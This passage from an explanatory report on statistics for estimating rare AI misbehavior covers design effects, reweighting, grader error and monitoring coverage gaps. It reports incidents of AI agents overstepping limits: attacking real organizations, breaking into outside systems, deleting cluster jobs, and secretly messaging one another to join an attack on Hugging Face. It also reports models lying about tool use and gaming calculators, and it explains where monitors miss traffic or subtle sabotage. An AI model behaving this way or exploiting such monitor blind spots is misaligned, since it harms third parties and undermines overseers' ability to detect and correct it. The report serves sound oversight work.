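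Using a value of ρ from a more common misbehavior is risky. If every task's rate fell a hundredfold, ρ would fall about a hundredfold too. In the example where 1% of users are affected, ρ is only about 0.001. The design effect is then 1.03 with 30 sessions per user, which is too small to notice, but 10.9 with 10,000 sessions per user. However, ρ is close to 1 for even a very rare misbehavior if a few prompts trigger it nearly every time.

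### What repeated runs have shown

Measured values of ρ are mostly well above 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems under two prompts. Across the 14 models with clean data, the median ρ was 0.744. About 80% of problems passed all five runs or failed all five. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge the same answers ten times. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

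Both studies concern common outcomes, and safety data are scarcer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Each response was labeled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests changed label at least once, and the rest received the same label all 20 times. At temperature 0, only 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Runs of one prompt are thus more alike at low temperature, so a ρ measured at temperature 0 will overstate the clustering in a product that runs at temperature 1.

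Based on these results, Larsen recommends sampling each request several times. This helps determine whether a particular request is unsafe, since for one of the models a single sample agreed with the majority label only 92.5% of the time. For estimating an average rate over many requests, new requests usually improve the estimate more than new samples of the same requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to statistics for language-model tests, illustrated the gain from resampling with questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case ρ = 1/3, and unlimited resampling would cut the variance to a third of its single-sample value. With the median ρ that Zhou and colleagues later measured, unlimited resampling cuts the variance only to about three quarters, which narrows a confidence interval by 14%.

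New tasks cost more than new runs, however, and Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that yields the most precision for a fixed budget. In terms of ρ it is

m = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ · (cost of a task / cost of a run) )

If a task costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.3, the best m is about 15 runs per task. The budget for 100 tasks with 100 runs each would also cover 174 tasks with 15 runs each. This change raises the effective number of runs from 326 to about 500 and lowers the cautious bound for a clean sample from 3% to 1.7%. The study needs at least two or three runs of every task to estimate ρ.

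The right interval also depends on which tasks the claim covers. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, an interval that treated all runs as independent was about half as wide as needed for predicting performance on new problems. For the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as needed, because it counted the fixed differences between problems as noise. Similarly, the clean sample of 10,000 runs justifies the claim that the average rate on those 100 tasks is below 0.03%, but users will bring other tasks, so a check against field data needs the bound for new tasks.

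### Standard errors for clustered events

Once some events have occurred, a designer can estimate the effect of clustering directly, without a model of how rates vary. Miller adapted a method from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. Here s is the outcome of one run (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), s̄ is the average over all n runs, and a cluster is a group of related runs. The differences s − s̄ are added up within each cluster, and the squared standard error of the average is the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by n². The result is close to the ordinary standard error if the outcomes within a cluster are unrelated, while each cluster counts as one observation if they are identical.

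In tests of Anthropic's models, the adjustment for clustering ranged from trivial to large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, 9.3, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H, also a reading test, has only three or four questions per passage, and its ratio was 1.10. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its ratio was 1.88.

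For rare events the formula becomes very simple. Since s̄ is nearly zero, a cluster's total is roughly its number of events, k_c. The standard error of the total count is then √(Σk_c²), where independent events would give √(Σk_c), and the design effect is approximately

D ≈ Σk_c² / Σk_c

The assistant in the earlier example made 200 false claims of tool use in 100,000 turns, spread over 90 tasks. Suppose 50 of these tasks contained one false claim, 30 contained two and 10 contained nine. The sum of squares is 50 + 120 + 810 = 980, so D is 980/200 = 4.9, and the 200 events carry as much information as about 41 independent ones. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.14% to 0.26% per turn, while treating the turns as independent would have given 0.17% to 0.23%.

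The design effect D also applies when comparing laboratory and field counts. The standard error of the log-ratio becomes √(D₁/k₁ + D₂/k₂), and the required numbers of events grow in proportion. Detecting a twofold difference takes about 33 events on each side if the events are independent, and about 160 if the design effect is 4.9 on both sides.

The formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no events, and it is unreliable when only a few clusters contain any. One alternative is to resample whole clusters with replacement many times and recompute the rate each time. Zhou and colleagues did this with problems as the clusters and found that 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in a ranking of 16 models were statistically indistinguishable. These methods are not new, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes clustered intervals from the output of common testing software, describes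 all its methods as decades old.

A comparison of two models can avoid much of the clustering if both run the same tasks, because the task difficulty they share cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The design effect then uses the ρ for these differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, computes its design effect from paired differences on each task. A field check can seldom do the same, since users do not bring identical sessions to two models.

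### One cause, many events

In the examples so far, events cluster because some tasks or users are riskier. Agents can also affect one another, and then a single event can lead to hundreds more.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. The test comprised 122 runs of seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

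| What counts as an event | Events | Runs | Rate | 95% interval if events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsanctioned action | 19 | 122 | 16 per 100 runs | 9 to 24 per 100 runs |
| A run with at least one action | 10 | 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| The same, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

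The actions are not independent, so the interval in the first row is too narrow. Counting runs is better, but the runs were also connected. AISI says the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent left accounts and files on a public site, and later agents found and used them. In all 122 runs, agents also attempted the same kind of challenge, with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI declines to say how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

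The pooled 8.2% also depends on the mix of models. AISI ran Mythos 5 more often than most of the others. Weighting the seven models equally would give 3.4% from the same data.

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation were connected much more closely. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes the evaluation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It involved tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

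The 700 agents were 58% of the 1,200 in contact with one another, with an interval of 56% to 61% if the agents had decided independently. They were at most about 3.5% of all the agents launched. Both percentages are less precise than a count of 700 suggests, because the agents were working on shared projects and recruiting one another. For predicting another evaluation, they are much closer to a single observation. One incident in one evaluation of this kind gives a 95% interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number of incidents per evaluation, a factor of about 220.

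Whether agents misbehave independently or in clusters changes the risk estimate even when the average rate is the same. Suppose the average rate is 70 per million. If agents act independently, a service that launches a million of them is almost certain to see misbehavior. If they misbehave only in incidents of 700, the service has about a 10% chance of seeing any misbehavior, but when it does, it faces 700 cases at once. In that case, an auditor who sees a clean record over a million agents has learned very little. For behavior that can spread between agents, it is best to estimate the number of incidents and their size separately, and to measure exposure by counting groups of agents that could not have influenced other groups.

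### From the test mix to the field mix

A developer who knows how often each type of task occurs in the field can *reweight* the test results to match. Divide the tasks into types, called strata, compute the rate r in each, and average these rates with the field shares w as weights:

reweighted rate = Σ w · r

Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 tests, mostly on tasks that need tools, while most field sessions are ordinary chat.

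| Stratum | Test runs | Events | Rate | Share of field sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with tools | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chat without tools | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 90% |

The raw laboratory rate is 41 in 10,000, or 0.41%. The reweighted rate is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.095%, about a quarter as high. A field rate near 0.1% would make the raw figure look like a poor prediction, although the laboratory had measured both strata well enough to predict the field rate.

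Reweighting reduces precision. A stratum with weight w, n runs and k events adds w²k/n² to the variance, so here the standard error is 0.046%, almost half the estimate. Nearly all of the variance comes from the single event in the chat stratum. The 41 events therefore give about as much relative precision as four events would in an unweighted sample.

Before there are any events, a designer can estimate the loss from the weights alone. Give each run a weight equal to its stratum's field share divided by its test share, which is 0.125 for tool runs and 4.5 for chat runs. The *effective sample size* is

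n_eff = (Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²)

with the sums taken over all runs. In the example it is 10,000² / 40,625, or about 2,460. The formula treats all strata as having the same rate. If the overweighted stratum has a lower rate than the others, as chat does here, the loss is smaller.

If neither stratum shows any events, the bound on the field rate must allow for all the risk being in the stratum with the least testing relative to its use. Here that is chat, which makes up 90% of use but had only 2,000 test runs. The rule of three for chat, multiplied by its share of use, gives a bound of 0.9 × 3/2,000 = 0.135%, which equals 3/N (0.03%) times the largest weight (4.5). The 8,000 clean runs with tools do not lower this bound. A developer who plans for a zero-event bound should therefore allocate test runs in proportion to field use, while one who wants to count events should do more runs where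 events are common.

In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text made up 112 of the 876 prompts. Models complied with 45.9% of them, which adds 5.9 percentage points to the benchmark's average compliance rate. In a service where such requests are 1% of the harmful ones, they would add about 0.5 points. Reweighting by Larsen's categories is difficult because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and 292 of them, a third of the total, fell into the category "other". Reweighting would assume that "other" requests in the field resemble those in the benchmark, and there is no way to check that from the counts.

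A stratum that the tests never covered cannot be given a weight, because its share of the test is zero. Suppose that 2% of field sessions are in a language that nobody tested. Without further assumptions, the rate there could be anything up to 100%, so the overall rate could be above 2% however clean the tests were. The developer can run tests in that language, restrict the claim to the other 98% of use, or assume a limit on the rate in that language and publish the assumption. If the assumed limit is ten times the 0.095% measured elsewhere, the language adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The field study should then sample that language first, because 300 clean sessions would lower the upper bound there to roughly the assumed limit.

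Drawing test prompts from real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations from the older model, removes most of the need for reweighting. But the sample reflects the mix of users and tasks during the period it came from, and that mix changes over time.

### Changes from week to week

Sessions in the same week share a model version, a harness, current events and perhaps a school term. Weeks are therefore clusters, like users and tasks, but much larger. With seven million sessions a week, the design effect can be large even if ρ is tiny.

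It is easier to work with the relative spread of the weekly rates. If the true rate typically varies by a fraction c around its average from week to week, and a sample contains k events spread evenly over w weeks, the relative standard error of the estimated average is about

√(1/k + c²/w)

If the rate's week-to-week coefficient of variation, c, is 0.3, then 100 events from one week give a relative standard error of 32%. Collecting 10,000 events in that week lowers it only to 30%, while 100 events spread over four weeks lower it to 18%. With c = 0.3, a one-week field check can't distinguish a forecast that is wrong by less than a factor of about 1.8 from ordinary weekly variation, no matter how many sessions it covers. The developer needs an estimate of c from several weeks of past data, as OpenAI has for its own traffic.

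A quick check is to compare the variance of the weekly counts with their mean. For Poisson counts, the two are equal on average. Suppose reviewers examine the same number of sessions each week for eight weeks and find 12, 9, 31, 11, 14, 8, 10 and 13 events. The mean is 13.5 and the variance is 54, four times as large. If the rate had been constant, variation this great would occur in only about 2 of 10,000 such samples. The 108 events therefore estimate the long-run rate about as precisely as 27 independent events would.

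Most of the excess comes from the third week. The reviewers should find out what happened then, because a faulty release that affected everyone for three days calls for a different forecast than a rate that varies at random. Averaging over more weeks works only if the rate varies around a stable level. If users gradually shift to longer agent tasks, or the developer changes the system's instructions in week five, the earlier weeks reflect different conditions, and including them biases the estimate.

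Weeks without events raise the same problem as tasks without events. If ten weeks pass without an event, tens of millions of sessions put a very low upper bound on the average rate in those weeks. But ten weeks are only ten observations for predicting future weeks, and up to 26% of weeks could still contain a burst.

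## Missed events, false alarms and unlogged traffic

The formulas so far mostly treat the observed count as a count of true events. A field study usually has flags instead. The grader that raises them makes mistakes and can label only recorded traffic.

### From flags to a rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true events that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of clean sessions that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is π, the share of all sessions that the grader flags is

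q = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)

where π · Se comes from true events and the rest from false alarms. Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists use to turn the share of positive test results into the share of people who have a disease:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 300 of 100,000 sessions. The raw flag rate is 0.3%, and the corrected rate is 0.002/0.899, or 0.22%. About 100 of the 300 flags are false alarms, and the other 200 are the 90% of roughly 222 true events that the grader caught.

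At low rates, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate far more than a large error in the sensitivity. If the true specificity were 99.8%, the corrected rate would fall by half, to 0.11%. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only to 0.25%.

Using the same grader in the laboratory and the field does not cancel these errors. Suppose the true rate is 1% in the laboratory and 0.01% in the field. This grader flags 1.0% of laboratory runs and 0.109% of field sessions, so the flag rates differ by a factor of 9, although the true rates differ by a factor of 100. The false-alarm rate is the same in both settings, but false alarms make up nearly all of the field flags.

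### When almost every flag is false

Now suppose the behavior occurs in 1 in a million sessions and the same grader reads 10 million. Ten sessions contain the behavior, and the grader flags nine of them. It also flags 0.1% of the clean sessions, about 10,000, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 is correct.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is useless here. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one sample to the next, which hides the nine extra flags, and the estimated rate comes out negative about 46% of the time. The designer would also have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 1 in a million, and measuring it that precisely takes about a billion sessions already known to be clean.

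Every flag therefore needs a second check. If a person spends five minutes on each, 10,009 flags take about 830 hours. A second grader with the same error rates can reduce this work if its mistakes are independent of the first grader's. It would pass on about 10 of the false alarms and 8 of the true events, leaving a person 18 transcripts to read, but overall sensitivity would fall to 81%. Assuming independence is optimistic when both graders are language models, because a session that misleads one will often mislead the other. If the second grader repeated even a tenth of the false alarms, a person would have about 1,000 transcripts to read.

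Once checking has removed the false alarms, the estimate no longer depends on specificity. With K verified events, the estimated rate is K/(Se · N), where Se is the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the second grader and the human reader.

If no event survives the check, the sensitivity enters the zero-event bound in the same way. A session adds to the verified count only if the behavior occurs and the procedure catches it, which has probability π · Se. The rule of three limits that product to 3/N, so the bound on the true rate is

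3 / (Se · N)

For 10 million sessions, this is 3 in 10 million with perfect detection, 3.3 at 90% sensitivity, 6 at 50% and 30 at 10%.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate, usually from a small test. If a grader catches 45 of 50 known events, the 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is about 80%, and dividing 3/N by that gives a bound of 3.75/N. Each of the two limits can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence. To guarantee 95%, each limit can be set at 97.5%, which gives 3.7/N and 78%, and a combined bound of 4.7/N.

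### Measuring what the grader misses

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions can measure the grader's sensitivity to common behaviors, but not to a 1-in-a-million one. If an auditor reads 10,000 unflagged sessions and finds nothing, the upper bound on the rate of missed events is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate of the behavior itself. The 10 million sessions could then contain up to 3,000 missed events alongside the nine that the grader caught, so the audit shows only that the sensitivity is at least 0.3%. To show that the grader caught at least half of the events, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million unflagged sessions and find none.

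Graders that output a score can make audits more efficient, because the auditor can read more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. This helps find misbehavior the grader narrowly missed, but not kinds of misbehavior it fails to detect at all, since those sessions score as low as ordinary ones.

Developers therefore test their graders on *planted positives*, transcripts constructed to contain the misbehavior. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, describes the practice in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. OpenAI and Anthropic both use such synthetic attacks to assess the monitors that read transcripts of their internal agents. A designer can plant as many as the budget allows, so the rarity of the real behavior doesn't limit the sample size.

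Tests with planted events can overstate a monitor's sensitivity, because planted events may be easier to spot than real ones. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI had an agent try to covertly sabotage changes to the company's code, and the monitor caught it with perfect performance. OpenAI called the test unrealistically straightforward in many ways. More plants of the same kind would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the bias. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant misbehavior and 20% of subtle misbehavior, and a third of real events are subtle. Its true sensitivity is 70%, but a test made only of blatant plants would give an estimate of about 95%, however large the test is.

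A planted transcript handed directly to the grader tests only the grader. If a tester instead deliberately misbehaves through an ordinary account, the result also depends on whether the system logs the session, the monitor samples it and the human reviewer recognizes it. The sensitivity in 3/(Se · N) has to include all of these steps.

Known real events are a better test, but there are few of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found all four incidents already known to Anthropic. Four out of four gives a 95% lower limit of 47% on the search's sensitivity, and even that is probably too high, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner and the people who designed the search knew what those incidents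 looked like.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Anthropic's search is an example of *two-phase sampling*, in which a quick screen covers everything and a more intensive check covers only part of it. The screen looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, in about 481 million transcripts. It selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed without finding another incident of similar or worse severity. Screening reduced the number of transcripts to review by a factor of about 50, but the search would have missed any break-in whose transcript contained none of the signs the screen looked for.

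If the second phase covers some unflagged sessions as well, the study can estimate the grader's errors from the traffic itself. *Prediction-powered inference* does this for large sets of machine labels. The machine labels all N sessions, people label a random n of them, and the estimate is

(machine rate on all N) + (average of human label − machine label on the n)

Labels are 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise, so a missed event adds 1 to the sum of differences and a false alarm subtracts 1. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimator, this method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity from another study, but the human labels must be correct.

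Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of a million sessions, the grader again has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and the budget covers 2,000 human reviews. The grader flags 9,990 sessions, or 0.999%. If the reviewers find three missed events and one false alarm, the correction adds 2/2,000, or 0.1 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 1.1%.

The standard error is roughly √(disagreement rate/n), where n is the number of human reviews, because the million machine labels add almost nothing to it. Here the human and the machine disagree on 0.2% of sessions, so the 2,000 reviews give the same precision as nearly 10,000 human labels without a grader.

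The designer can improve the estimate by choosing which sessions people read. For a fixed budget, the best number of reviews in each group is proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of traffic and p is the share of its sessions that are true events. Flagged sessions are 1% of traffic and 90% of them are true events, which gives 0.003. Unflagged sessions are 99% of traffic and about 0.1% of them are missed events, which gives 0.031. So about 170 reviews should go to flagged sessions and 1,830 to unflagged ones.

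| Use of the 2,000 human reviews | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no machine labels | 0.22 |
| Random sample that corrects a million machine labels | 0.10 |
| 170 flagged and 1,830 unflagged sessions | 0.08 |
| Flagged sessions only | 0.007, but the estimate omits the 0.1 points of missed events |

Reading only flagged sessions gives the wrong answer, even though it looks the most precise. The best allocation is also fragile, because its 1,830 unflagged sessions contain fewer than two missed events on average. About 16% of the time they contain none, in which case the estimate omits missed events and its calculated standard error is too small.

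None of this helps when the rate is 1 in a million. The machine's label then differs from the human's in 0.1% of sessions, almost always because of a false alarm, so 2,000 random reviews leave a standard error 700 times the rate being estimated. Checking every flag removes the false alarms but not the missed events, and at that rate the only practical way to estimate those is with planted positives.

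### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reviews the coding agents its employees use. The monitor reviews sessions after they end, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). It runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covers the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. AiNews reports that it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

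The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of highest-severity behavior, assuming independent trajectories. It uses sample sizes of 20 million and 50 million because "tens of millions" is too vague for an exact bound.

| Sensitivity of the monitor | 20 million trajectories | 50 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 17 million |
| 90% | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 15 million |
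| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 8.3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

The choice of row matters much more than the choice of column, but OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently quantify how much the monitor misses on real traffic. Its best field evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. If employees reported 10 interactions, that would imply a sensitivity of at least 74%, and 30 reports would imply at least 90%. But employees mostly report what they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison doesn't rule out subtler misbehavior. Competent scheming would be hard for both employees and the monitor to spot, so I wouldn't use the 90% row for scheming.

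The moderate alerts don't give a rate for ordinary use either. A thousand alerts in 20 to 50 million trajectories is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000, but many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking misbehavior to test the system. The rate in ordinary use must be lower, and finding out how much lower requires a separate count of the deliberate tests.

Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, falls outside the monitor's coverage. That sounds negligible, but it can dominate the bound. If a share u of traffic is unmonitored and the rate there is at most r, the bound on the overall rate is

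(1 − u) · 3/(Se · N) + u · r

With u at 0.1% and no assumption about r, the overall rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. For the unmonitored traffic to add no more than 1 in 6.7 million, its rate would have to be below about 1 in 6,700. It may well be that low, but the monitor's data can't show it, and employees who build custom set-ups may use agents differently from their colleagues.

### Traffic that monitoring did not reach

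Anthropic's gaps are larger, and it has described them in more detail. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, lists the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read. The last two columns below show what those shares mean for a million units of traffic in which the monitor finds nothing, assuming 90% sensitivity throughout.

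| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Units read per million | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, common agent set-ups | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| High-impact tool calls, common coding agents | 25% | 250,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1 in 600 |
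| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 200 | 1 in 60 |

The 90% figure is probably too high for the two rows on extended reasoning, because the monitor for that traffic receives the model's output without the prompt. Further filtering leaves about 50 trajectories a week for people to read.

rud.is adds that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If six misbehaving runs fall in such traffic, the chance that the monitor reads even one of them is 1.2%. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to Anthropic's argument that it would notice misbehaving models, since it learned of its break-ins only from a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. At that sampling rate, routine monitoring could hardly have found them.

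A low sampling rate does not bias an estimate if the sampling is random and the rate is known. One event found at 0.2% represents about 500, although the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 2,800. Inconsistent sampling is worse because the count can't be scaled up reliably. It also makes trends hard to read. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models by agents. If the monitored share of some traffic rises from 0.2% to 50%, the number of events found there will rise about 250-fold even if the models behave as before.

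Some traffic was never logged. rud.is recounts a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use nobody logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions made the agent start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. An event like this can't simply be added to the numerator of a monitored rate, because the denominator doesn't include the sessions it came from. Any misbehavior in the same traffic that nobody noticed would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

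The largest gap concerned the *classifiers*, separate models that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the conversations of contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so a dashboard would have shown zero flags for this traffic whatever the contractors had asked.

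Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could fill part of the gap by running a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over them. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that this flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and that reviewers read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. At 90% sensitivity, zero events in 133 million exchanges give an upper bound of 1 in 40 million.

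The exposure unit should be a person, though, because Anthropic reasons that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction. With 50,000 clean contractors, the bound is only about 1 in 15,000 people. Counting people does have the advantage that a persistent misuser gives the grader many chances. With 20 incriminating exchanges and an independent 20% chance of catching each one, the grader would catch that person 99% of the time.

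### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 is one of the few incident reports with a denominator. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* gives six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six involved the same organization, so there were three incidents. The design effect is about (16 + 1 + 1)/6 = 3, which means the six runs carry about as much information as two independent ones.

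The denominator was also incomplete. The AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a set that, like the others, had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was not discovered until August. A count at the end of June would have found no incidents for the year, although at least two had already happened. Counts for recent months are therefore provisional, and a developer who compares them with older months will tend to see a false improvement.

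An event can also go uncounted after someone has seen it. US Representative Casar, in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, notes that an OpenAI team had observed its agents' unauthorized messages to one another by late May, but nobody escalated them. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. If a detection procedure relies on people to report what they see, its sensitivity also depends on how often they do so.

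When exposure data are missing, Pan and colleagues use the narratives only to classify causes. They want registries to publish the deployed population or the amount of use alongside the reports.

Comparing shares of reports doesn't require usage figures, but it assumes the assistants have other kinds of faults at similar rates. Suppose 30 of 100 reports about assistant A concern deleted files, against 10 of 100 about assistant B. A may delete files more often than B, or it may delete files no more often but have fewer faults of other kinds.

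## What published comparisons of forecast and field rates have found

The most detailed public check of laboratory rates against field rates is the study by Williams and colleagues, which forecast how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Both rates count assistant turns, and the same grader labels both sets, which avoids two problems that weakened several of the counts above. OpenAI published the study in June 2026, and a July version has some corrected wording and the same figures.

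### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers forecast every category the same way they forecast lying about tools. They draw many user messages at random from recent real conversations with an older model, have the new model write one reply to each, and use a GPT-5 grader to label the replies for one category of misbehavior at a time.

Replaying a single reply leaves out the user's reaction to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

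The data consist of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception. The sample excludes business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The field rates therefore apply to ordinary consumer chat and provide little information about agents.

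Only GPT-5.4 had a blind forecast, meaning one made before the researchers saw the field results. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the field results. The second set came too late to inform the release. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when field data on those models already existed.

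### How close the forecasts came

Three releases and 20 categories give 60 pairs of forecast and field rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A correlation this high is easier to achieve than it seems, because GPT-5.4's field rates run from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, and any forecast that ranks the common behaviors above the rare ones will correlate strongly with them. One such forecast is that every category keeps GPT-5.2's field rate. The table compares the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, using the published rates.

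| GPT-5.4, 20 categories | Deployment Simulation | GPT-5.2's field rate, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the field rate, log scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Categories within a factor of 2 | 15 | 13 |
| Categories where this forecast was the closer one | 11 | 9 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5.1 |

The largest error is on calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns and observed at 35.2. If the replays covered about 200,000 turns, as the size of the GPT-5.2 sample suggests, the forecast rests on about three events. The field rate would have produced about 70, a difference too large to be due to chance.

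Four other forecasts were off by more than a factor of two. They concern extremist content, claims of real-world experiences, encouraging emotional dependence on the model (10.6 forecast, 32.1 observed), and "fabricated facts", in which the model states something that its own reasoning marks as untrue (127.2 forecast, 322.3 observed). All five large errors were underestimates, which is the worse direction for a safety forecast. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 1.5.

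### The test against the old rates

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers had committed to a formal test of whether the simulation beats the unchanged-rate forecast. It scores each forecast p against the observed field rate q by

score = −[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and over many samples the true rate scores lowest. For each category, the researchers subtracted the old rate's score from the simulation's. Multiplied by 100,000, the difference is −97 for lying about tools, where the simulation was far better, and +100 for fabricated facts, where it was far worse. The difference for calculator hacking is +57. The total over all 20 categories is +65, so the old rates did slightly better overall.

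The test checks whether such a total could arise by chance by flipping the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. About 66% of the combinations favor the simulation at least as much as the real data do (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that the simulation predicts better than assuming that rates stay the same.

I don't think this settles the question for rare behaviors, because three or four common categories determine the total score and rare ones have almost no weight. The difference for extremist content is −1.4, about a seventieth of the difference for fabricated facts, although the simulation was off by a factor of 3.5 on extremist content and the old rate by a factor of five.

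A typing error in one category was enough to change the sign of the total. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. With 74 as the old rate, the total was −156, in the simulation's favor (p = 0.20). Correcting that number alone changed the total to +65.

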